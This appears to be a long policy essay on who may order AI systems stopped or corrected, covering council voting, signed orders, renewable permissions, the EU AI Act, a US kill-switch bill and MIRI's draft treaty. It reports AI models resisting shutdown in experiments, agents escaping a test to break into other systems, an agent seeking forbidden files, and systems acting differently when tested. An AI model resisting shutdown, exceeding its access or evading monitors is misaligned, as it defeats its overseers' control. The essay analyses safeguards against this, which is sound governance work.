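Rising majorities suit AI less well than they suit terrorism. Ackerman had two good reasons for them, because a detained person suffers more with every month and public fear fades if no further attack comes. But a faulty AI model does not become safer by being switched off. In a council of thirty, his percentages would require 18 votes, then 21, then 24. In the voting model, honest governments would still find 24 votes for a needed stop 97% of the time, but if the host state and three allies refused, the chance would fall to 51%. Rising majorities would also prevent the decades-long halt that Barnett and Scher have in mind. That is probably right, since a halt that long is a permanent policy and states should agree to it by treaty.

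A third possibility is to let the system restart when it meets a technical condition. The UN sanctions on Iraq were also tied to a condition, but it had two flaws. The Security Council had to agree that Iraq had met it, so a permanent member could still veto the lifting of sanctions. Iraq also had to prove that it no longer had banned weapons, and absence is very hard to prove. An AI order should name a test and the engineers who will run it, and the shutdown should end without another vote once they certify that the system has passed.

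A testable condition is specific, such as "the system opens no outside accounts in 10,000 trial runs" rather than "the system is safe". Passing all 10,000 runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. A port system that runs a million times a day could still fail 300 of those times. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as at work, which a capable system might not do if it recognises a test.

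None of the three is good enough alone, but they can be combined. The official's own order would last a few days. A majority could continue it for a month at a time, and the engineers' certificate could end it at any point. Each renewal would need a larger majority only if the engineers had looked for the fault and could not find it, because governments would then be more likely to be keeping the system off out of suspicion of a rival. A stop would end when too few governments supported it, so this arrangement is less cautious than requiring more votes to restart a system than to stop it, but it prevents a small group from keeping somebody else's system off permanently.

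The Fable 5 stop lasted 19 days, so under this scheme the council would have had to vote on it once, a few days after the order.

### A slower path for corrections

Since a correction can wait while a stop is in force, the council has time to test a proposed change on a copy, hear from the countries it would affect, and try it in one port before the other twenty-nine. The council can require a larger majority to approve a correction than to continue a stop, perhaps two-thirds, and can require the developer to keep the old version. Changing which principal the system accepts should be the hardest change to approve, and might need the consent of every member's own government.

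The line between stopping and correcting is not always clear. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned checks requests before they reach the model. It changes what users can get from the model but leaves the model unchanged, and engineers can remove it. Cancelling a system's passwords or cutting its internet access is similar. An official could safely have the power to order such restrictions for a few days, since they do less harm than a full stop and are about as easy to undo. Retraining belongs on the slow path even if the developer says the change is small, because nobody can be sure what else it has altered.

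Developers also routinely update their systems without asking any council. If every update had to take the slow path, they would put off repairs, including safety repairs. The rule should therefore cover only changes the authority orders, plus any change to the principal, whoever makes it.

A slow path puts pressure on the countries that are losing money. After six weeks with idle cranes, port states may accept a bad correction to get their system back. One protection is to let them run the old version under tight restrictions while the argument continues, provided the engineers can contain the fault that way.

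### Systems that hospitals and power grids depend on

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a stop is easier to undo than a correction. That may be false for systems that people depend on to stay alive. If a patient dies because a stop order has turned off a hospital's AI system, the order's expiry won't undo the death. If a country uses AI to direct its air defences, a stop during an attack could lose it a war, so a rival would have a strong reason to raise a false alarm when it attacked.

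The effects of a short interruption can far outlast it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand over the following days. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The accident also shows the risk of quick corrections, since it began with a change that reached every customer at once.

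The earlier formula for β gives an idea of how much heavy dependence should matter to a council. Two votes out of five was the best threshold for a stop when one alarm in ten was real and a missed emergency did 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the two do equal harm, β rises from 0.09 to 9, and the best threshold is three votes. Requiring four would be right only if a needless stop did more than about seven times as much harm as a missed emergency. These figures assume honest members and no deadline. Under those assumptions, heavy dependence is a good reason to require a majority, but not to give every state a veto.

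A better protection is to make stops less damaging before anyone needs one. Before connecting a hospital or a power station to an AI system, an operator could be required to show that staff can manage without the system for three days, and to practise this every year. The official could also order a partial stop, which cuts the system off from outside networks but leaves it running the wards. These measures cost money, and operators under pressure to save will want to skip them. Developers have a worse incentive, because one whose system is indispensable has little to fear from a stop order and so gains by making customers dependent and fallbacks rare.

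Exempting critical systems altogether would give every host state a reason to describe its leading AI system as part of its national defence. But it is hard to imagine any government letting an international official control the off switch for a system that really does defend the country. For those systems, a council could probably only ask the host state to keep a working switch of its own and prove that it has one.

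### Schmitt's objection

Schmitt thought that limits like these could not work. In 1922 he wrote his best-known sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that legislators write laws for normal conditions and can't list in advance every emergency or what it will take to end it. Somebody therefore has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. The rules do not bind that person while she is deciding, so she will respect a time limit only if she chooses to. Kalyvas, who is critical of dictatorship, finds the same reasoning throughout the institution's history in *Dictatorship*, namely that necessity "knows no law" once survival becomes the absolute aim.

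The drafters of an AI treaty will not foresee every emergency, just as the oil importers of 1974 could not. States can still leave open what counts as an emergency while settling who declares it, who acts, for how long and by what means. In Rome, the Senate asked for a dictator, a consul named him, and he then took command, so none of them alone decided on emergency rule. Ackerman goes further and would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, because outsiders can't check a government's claim that one is coming. Waiting that long could be fatal with AI. A treaty could instead require a recorded event, such as an agent breaking out of a closed test, which would also leave less of the decision to the official.

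An official with a stop switch is also much weaker than a Roman dictator, who commanded soldiers he could turn against the Senate. If engineers build the switch so that it can halt a system but cannot load a new version of it, the official can't exceed her powers without help.

Ackerman doesn't believe that wording alone restrains anybody. "Lawyers are cheap", he writes, and a president can always find some to stretch a text. He relies on other people refusing to obey, and wants them to know easily when to refuse. If the law requires 80 votes out of 100 and the government got 75, a court can say so in a sentence, and every prison governor then knows that the emergency is over. With a published end date, the staff of a data centre could know this too. Ackerman's view is close to van den Berge's account of Rome, where the restraints were informal and lasted until generals with loyal armies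 ignored them.

Schmitt's objection still applies in two cases. First, a host state that controls the data centre can always decide that an order does not apply to it, and the council's rules cannot prevent that. Second, an official may have the power to correct AI systems as well as stop them. In a 1921 book, Schmitt distinguished between a dictator who suspends a constitution to save it and one who uses his power to create a new one. An official who can only stop AI systems is at most the first kind. If she could also change whom they obey, she could make them answer to her alone, and the expiry of her original powers would no longer limit her.

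## From an order to a stopped system

An official who has validly ordered a stop still depends on other people to carry it out. Suppose the thirty port states have given an official the power to halt their system, and she uses it at two in the morning. Her order goes to a ministry in the host state, which passes it on to the developer. The developer shuts down its model and asks the cloud operator, whose servers run the rest of the system, to stop that part too. The order can fail at any of these steps.

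### Who can refuse

The host state may argue that the trigger has not occurred or that the official has exceeded her mandate. A government that wants to comply may still lack the legal means, because in many countries a treaty binds the state but gives officials no power over a private company until the legislature passes a law. Perez found no American law written for AI that lets the government halt a running system, and the June 2026 directive against Fable 5 relied on export controls instead. Each port state would therefore need to pass a law beforehand that makes a valid order binding on companies in its territory.

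A developer can challenge a shutdown order in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban because the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect. The court held it in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the first ruling covered only the first ban. An order that halts all of a developer's models over a fault in one of them would be open to the same challenge. In South Korea, a company may refuse a government request for an emergency shutdown if it has "good cause", so the system could keep running while the company argues about its reasons.

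The cloud operator may have no duty to help. Its contract probably obliges it to keep its customer's service running, and it may be based in a third country. Perez found no law in force that addresses such companies. His example is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant later said that nobody could force the others to do anything, because they would have quit.

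An AI system has no legal right to refuse an order to stop, but it may resist. Perez cites experiments in which some models interfered with their own shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow it. Those situations were artificial, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless ones found a resistance rate of only about 16%. A model can only produce requests, which an ordinary program carries out. Whatever the model produces, engineers can stop that program by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connections, as long as the system cannot reach those controls.

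### Six places to halt an agent

The model and the program that acts for it often run on servers belonging to different companies. Perez lists six sites where somebody can halt a running agent:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which generates new instructions | the developer | instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and other services | the business using the agent | any connection that nobody has cut |
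| The server that runs the program | that business or a cloud operator | a program that somebody or something can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | the developer | the program, with requests already under way |
| The processors | the chip maker or a regulator | chips already in use, since export controls cover only who may acquire them |
| The power supply | the electricity company or data centre | effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

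Stopping the agent at any one of these sites is incomplete, and even stopping it at all six would not undo what it has already done. If the developer stops the port model at ten past two, a crane may still carry out its last instruction, and the accounts the system opened on other firms' computers remain open. The July 2026 attack exposed another site, the store of software packages through which OpenAI's agents sent each other messages. None of the laws and policies Perez examined covers it.

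Regulators can't act at these sites, so Perez would require each company to maintain a way to stop its own part. He would also require a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds everyone needed to stop it. For the ports, the plan might have the developer stop new instructions first, let the cranes set down their loads, cancel the passwords, save the logs and only then shut down the servers. Each company would confirm its step to the official, who would otherwise not know whether the system had stopped.

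A badly planned halt can cause a disaster. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the brakes lost air pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A stopped port could also contain things that are safe only while somebody looks after them, such as chemicals in cooled containers.

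### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents, which found no stop in about 80% of cases, also indicates whether the law or the technology is more often the obstacle. Its incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified 1,400 of them without seeing the other's answers, and Perez then dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

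Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, including any in which the maker withdrew the product after the harm was complete. Among the 241 stops, the most common kind was a company withdrawing its own system (76 cases), followed by orders from government agencies (58) and courts (41). Technical cut-offs built into the system accounted for only 32.

Perez also examined the other 972 cases and found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available. Nobody had the legal authority to carry out or compel one in 506 of those cases, and the technology did not exist in the other 126.

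For systems that act with little supervision, the pattern was reversed, and the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. That suggests a council with full legal authority could still have no working switch, but the evidence about software agents is thin. Fifteen of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez also made this comparison after the fact, not as a test of a preregistered hypothesis.

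The figure of 506 also depends on debatable classifications. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps, but he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers had matched and changed five.

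The database records things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm. The 80% figure therefore probably makes timely stops of AI systems look rarer than they are. It is not the chance that an attempt to stop a system will fail.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. They are the EU's AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

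Even among these, only the EU's law, Vietnam's and one of South Korea's are aimed at a running system. The Chinese rules instead suspend a service, and the California law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, the developer must repair, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. But none of the seven fully explains how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

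Except for the EU's, each of these laws belongs to a single country or state. The international agreements in the survey contain no binding stop requirement, so a new council would have to work through national laws that mostly do not exist yet. Company policies would not make up for the missing laws. Perez reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for halting one already in use.

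### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government this missing authority by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict an AI system or shut it down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Lieu urged Congress to pass it in 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Perez reported on 4 October that the House had referred the bill to a subcommittee and that it was not law.

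The draft law that Lieu posted would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down.

The Secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage would also count. The Secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

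The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft has no rule on whether the court may suspend the order while it hears the case, and this could matter more than the rest of the appeal procedure.

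Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would ruin it. One that earns a hundred times as much takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep the system running while it contested the order.

The draft also has gaps where the summer's events suggest the danger is greatest. It excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had left the test environment. An unreleased model has no revenue or outside users, so it also seems to fall outside the law, though the Secretary could change the definitions by rule.

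Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the posted draft is dated 13 July and OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised stronger objections, telling Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and that companies might treat its requirements as all the safety they need. The July timeline supports his first point, because the agents had working credentials within half an hour. But a company that has to maintain a working switch can use it without waiting for the Secretary.

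The bill gives other countries no role. If a council told the Secretary to stop an American system, she would still have to determine for herself that an incident had occurred, so the council would only be advising her. Congress could change this by letting her act on a valid council order alone, but that seems unlikely while the United States rejects international control of AI.

### Telling a valid order from a forged one

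A system that obeys stop orders must verify who sent them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Digital signatures offer much better protection. Each council member signs an order with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the order. The system could require valid signatures from at least *k* of the *n* members.

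The earlier table for five members also gives the risk of forgery if an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each member's key. Requiring three signatures instead of one cuts the attacker's chance of getting enough keys from 22.6% to 0.12%. But requiring more signatures also makes a real order harder to send. If each member is available to sign 90% of the time, requiring all five would block about four real orders in ten. These figures understate the risks if every government buys its key storage from the same supplier, since one flaw could expose or disable all the keys.

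Each order should also name the system, the action and an expiry time, and carry a number that the system accepts only once. Otherwise somebody could copy an old genuine order and send it again. A valid signature shows whose key signed the order, but not that the danger is real or that the official signed freely.

A forged stop might halt work at the ports for a night, while a forged correction could give an attacker lasting control of the system. The signatures required should therefore match the votes suggested earlier, ranging from the official's alone for a stop of a few days to every member's for replacing the keys, which changes whom the system obeys. If a stop order arrives with genuine signatures but too few of them, the system could cut its outside connections for an hour while staff telephone the council. It should ignore a correction that has too few signatures.

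Perez wants this check to take place outside the agent, so that the agent can't judge whether an order binds it or disable the means of enforcing it. This also requires less corrigibility, because the agent doesn't have to understand treaty law. It only has to leave the checking device alone and accept the result.

### A council as principal

Potham and Harms leave open whether the principal should be a company, a state or a council, since any of them could meet their conditions, such as certification and audits. But some of what they expect of a corrigible system would be difficult with a council in charge.

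The system should ask for advice before it does anything irreversible or ambiguous. A council that meets once a month can't answer in time, so it would need somebody on duty with authority to reply. The system should also volunteer information about its reasoning and possible flaws. Every delegate should get the same information, because a delegate who alone received it could steer the vote.

Their aim of strengthening the principal's control is also unclear when fifteen governments want one thing and fifteen want another. The developer could avoid this by defining the principal as the council's procedure. The system would accept only orders that enough members had validly signed, so no government could direct it alone. This also partly addresses the fear that the host state would have special influence over a system on its territory.

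### When the host state and the council disagree

Several parties usually have a claim on what an AI system does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user, and treats whose interests come first as a governance question that engineering alone cannot answer. A council and a host state add two more parties. If nobody has decided beforehand whose orders take precedence, the system may receive two genuine orders that contradict each other.

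A workable rule is that an order to stop takes precedence over an order to run, whoever gave it:

| Host state's order | Council's order | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| stop | keep running | stops |
| keep running | stop | stops |
| restart | stop, still in force | stays off |
| one correction | a different correction | stays stopped and unchanged |

Under this rule, the company and the host state keep their own means of stopping the system, and the system never has to decide which government is right. Because the rule favours stopping, the limits described earlier are needed to end a needless stop by the council. The rule does not protect the other twenty-nine countries if the host state switches the system off. A country that controls the data centre can do that under any rule, so the others would need backup arrangements.

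The host state can also ignore a stop order, and since it controls the building, it could have engineers replace the checking device or the keys. It would be a serious mistake to respond by designing the system to obey the council even against the people at its controls. Such a system would have to resist its operators, which corrigibility is meant to rule out, and nobody on site could correct it if the council's order were wrong or the keys had been stolen. Enforcement is better left to people. Other states can disconnect from the system, and cloud operators there can shut down the parts they run.

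### Permission that has to be renewed

Everything so far assumes that a system runs until somebody tells it to stop, so each refusal or deadlocked vote leaves it running. Developers could instead build it to run only with a permission that expires after, say, a day unless the council renews it, so that a deadlock would end with the system off.

Perez reports proposals for processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed a digital licence. Treating silence as a reason to stop is a much older idea. London's Metropolitan Railway put small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers of danger ahead. Under its 1898 rule book, a driver who set one off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Many chemical plants shut down automatically when they lose power or a control signal.

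If a permission lasts *T* hours and nobody renews it, the system runs for at most *T* hours after an alarm, and for *T*/2 on average if the alarm comes at a random moment. The council does not have to reach a decision. The average is 12 hours with a 24-hour permission and 30 minutes with a one-hour permission, compared with 18.8 hours for three agreements out of five in the earlier model.

Members would normally renew the permission automatically, so an alarm has to switch off automatic renewal and require them to sign again. Suppose the permission has 12 hours left and three of the five members must sign. With the earlier error rates and response times, the system would stop in over 99.9% of real emergencies, because three members would hardly ever mistakenly renew the permission in time. But it would also stop in 73% of false alarms, because too few of the governments willing to renew would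 answer within 12 hours.

Renewal does not help with problems that nobody has noticed. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal would have had its permission renewed daily for the 55 days before OpenAI found the break-in. Renewal also does not correct bad judgement. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no reason to stop the test, so they would presumably have renewed its permission.

#### When renewal fails by accident

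If one daily renewal in a thousand fails through a technical fault, the ports have about a 31% chance of at least one accidental shutdown each year. With hourly renewals at the same failure rate, they would have about nine a year. The council could make each permission last three days and renew it every day, so that one failed renewal would not stop the system. But the system could run for two to three days after members stopped renewing its permission, and a long outage would still shut it down. An enemy could also attack the office that issues the renewals and halt every system that depends on it, so the council would need several offices in different countries.

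A lapse can shut a system down in stages. The port system could first lose its connections to outside computers, then stop accepting new ships, while still handling those already in port until staff took over.

#### When a member withholds renewal for gain

If a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can switch the system off by not signing. In a group of five, three members must withhold their signatures under majority rule, but one is enough if renewal requires unanimity. Under the usual default, a rival that wants to stop a system has to make an accusation and find support for it. With renewable permission and a veto, it could refuse to sign until it got a trade concession.

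Control by a chip maker could be worse, because its home government might order it to withhold renewals from another country's systems. Countries that feared this would buy chips without the licence or build their own, and the council would lose control over their systems. So renewal should never depend on the signature of a single company or government. The agreement could also require renewals to continue automatically until somebody raises an alarm and gives reasons that outside engineers can check.

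Renewable permission best suits training runs and closed tests. An accidental halt there does little harm if the developer saves copies regularly, and ports and hospitals don't depend on the result. A system already in wide use should probably run until somebody stops it, with only its outside connections needing renewal. If nobody signed the renewal in time, the port system would then lose its connections to other firms' computers but keep unloading ships.

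## How existing and proposed AI rules handle emergencies

The European Commission can already act against an AI model without a vote of the European Union's member states, and no government has a veto, even over a model made by one of its own companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to take a general-purpose model off the market in all 27 member countries, and can fine a developer that refuses. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of work, and other companies build them into their own products.

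### Taking a model off the European market

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its AI Office normally begins by asking the developer for information. It can then test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* explains.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

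The Commission can skip most of these steps. The dialogue is optional, and only a request to reduce a risk requires a prior test of the model. As Article 93 is worded, the Commission could ask a developer on the first day of an emergency to withdraw its model. If the developer ignored the request, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine would take weeks to impose, because the developer would first get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

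The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a faster route. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The 21 days apply to preliminary findings, so they would not delay an interim order.

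An interim order requires evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act, so the Commission could not use one against a company that had followed every rule and still released a dangerous model. The regulation also sets no end date for such an order, which leaves open who can end it and when. A developer might also argue in court that the Commission had no power to create interim orders, because Article 93 doesn't mention them and an implementing regulation may only fill in the details of a law.

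The larger limit is geographical. If the port system ran on servers in Texas, the Commission could cut off ports in Rotterdam and Hamburg, but the system would keep running everywhere else. From December 2027 at the earliest, the Act will also require high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar. That will let operators stop the system, though Perez observes that such requirements rarely specify who may do so or what counts as a safe halt.

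### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers about their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitor models after release. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

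Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI. The report seems to have been premature, because in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was still describing investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the AI Office had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, 96 days after its powers took effect. The office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

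Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It was still gathering information as of 24 November. By then, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament had written to EU leaders asking them to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

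The attack on Hugging Face ended almost three weeks before the Commission had any power to act, and nobody has since reported an ongoing AI emergency that a withdrawal would have ended, so it would be unfair to call this a failed emergency response. But the four months do show that the Commission's time would go to establishing basic facts. It needed no vote of governments and had a legal route to an urgent order, but it lacked those facts. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

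Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the July attack. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think the law does not apply to such incidents. If they are right, the Commission could withdraw a faulty product but could not act on another escape from a laboratory.

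### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, in talks that left out chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House later that month.

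On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments would take the matter further in Shenzhen the following week and expected to share methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it had presumably carried no warnings by then. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

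A channel like this can save time only in getting a warning to the people who need it. That step took about 30 days in the Medicare case, so the saving could be large. But Australia is not part of the arrangement. Even if the agent had broken into a Chinese portal, the US government could have passed on a warning only after OpenAI had reported the break-in. The public statements do not oblige either government to stop a system when the other asks.

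Each side also has reasons to hesitate before warning the other. A warning reveals what a country's models can do and where its companies have lost control, and the other side might suspect a trick. Existing communication lines between the two countries have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

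Still, the channel may be a first step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has outlined how the two countries could move from rivalry to a full treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of that plan places secure lines between senior AI officials early, before any limits on training.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It is the most detailed draft of its kind, with fifteen articles and a commentary.

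**Articles I and II** ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can measure this capability in advance, the draft instead limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model near the state of the art in 2025, so it would end the training of new leading models.

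Article III sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, which acts by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work, and each Council member can veto its decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last thirty days and then need the Council's approval. She could, for instance, cut the upper training limit to 10²³, which would make runs between that and the old limit illegal. The article does not forbid her to issue the same change again on day 31, and it isn't clear whether a member could veto a change before the thirty days are up.

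Article IV requires both an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site to approve each medium-sized run in writing, so either can block it. If the inspectors err independently, at the rates used earlier for governments, they would approve about one in a hundred dangerous runs and block about one in ten harmless ones. During a run, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, and can keep it paused until it considers the run safe.

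Articles V to VII would require owners of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, to keep them in declared buildings that inspectors can enter. If the technical body decides that it cannot tell what the chips are doing, they would have to be switched off. The Council might also get a way to disable chips remotely.

The remaining articles of MIRI's proposed agreement cover research, intelligence gathering, disputes, amendments and withdrawal. Article XI gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. Article XII allows sanctions against anyone who tries to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities. A state can withdraw on twelve months' notice.

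#### Which way each rule leans

Since the two Council members are rivals, much depends on what happens when they disagree:

| Decision | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Starting a medium-sized training run | it does not start |
| Pausing a run that looks dangerous | it pauses, until one of them vetoes the order |
| An emergency change to a limit | it lapses after thirty days |
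| Running chips that inspectors cannot verify | the chips go off, unless one of them vetoes the technical body's finding |
| Disabling chips remotely | the chips stay on |
| Sending inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice | they stay at home |

The draft is strict about starting training runs. A deadlock beforehand means the run does not start, so nobody has to persuade a reluctant government to give anything up. The draft is much weaker once a run has started. If an American run began to look dangerous, the technical body could pause it without a vote, but the United States could veto the pause. The technical body also decides whether a paused run may resume, and China could block that permission indefinitely.

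MIRI modelled its rule on challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which such inspections go ahead by default. But under Article III of MIRI's draft, the Council must approve challenge inspections, and it acts only by consensus. Read literally, the draft would require the United States to agree to a surprise inspection of its own data centre.

#### Systems already in use

The draft barely covers a system like the one in the ports. It aims to stop dangerous models before they are trained, and it would let existing services continue. It concedes that a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe merely by running would require more intrusive controls on its use as well. As the text stands, the technical body could switch off the port system's chips if it couldn't tell what they were computing, but not because the system was breaking into other firms' computers.

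In May 2026, an OpenAI agent tried to reach forbidden files during a training run. A pause order would fit that case if the run was within the permitted size. It would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they were taking a test and the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's internal settings. MIRI could reply that nobody would have trained such a model under its agreement. That is a fair answer if countries adopt the agreement in time, but such models were already in use by late 2026.

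### Proposals without a veto

A related treaty draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors include Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the corrigibility paper. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Under Article III, the agency's Executive Council would have fifteen seats, divided as in the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. Members would try to reach consensus, and if they had not done so after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide.

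The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power as in MIRI's agreement, but the voting rules differ. After thirty days, a majority could keep her change in force over American or Chinese objections. Only ten members need to attend, so six governments could make that decision for everyone.

The 24-hour search for consensus may not be worth the delay. In the earlier model, eight of fifteen members would agree after about 17 hours on average, and the search would then hold up a majority that already existed. A shorter period for emergencies, say six hours, would be an easy improvement.

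Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, also from MIRI, is more a goal than a draft law. It covers how to carry out a halt but does not specify who decides or how fast, so either of these councils could control the switch.

According to an October 2026 article in IPS Journal, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety rules, compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent testing, and an international agency to coordinate a joint response when a system becomes dangerously capable. As the article describes it, the agency could not order a stop. The writer, a former official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), thinks it should also have an emergency mechanism.

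Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. If it resembles the Financial Stability Board, as its name suggests, it would bring national regulators together but could not give them orders. Perez cites a July 2026 statement in which 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for a stronger arrangement, an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

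### Thirty-six hours with an unwilling host state

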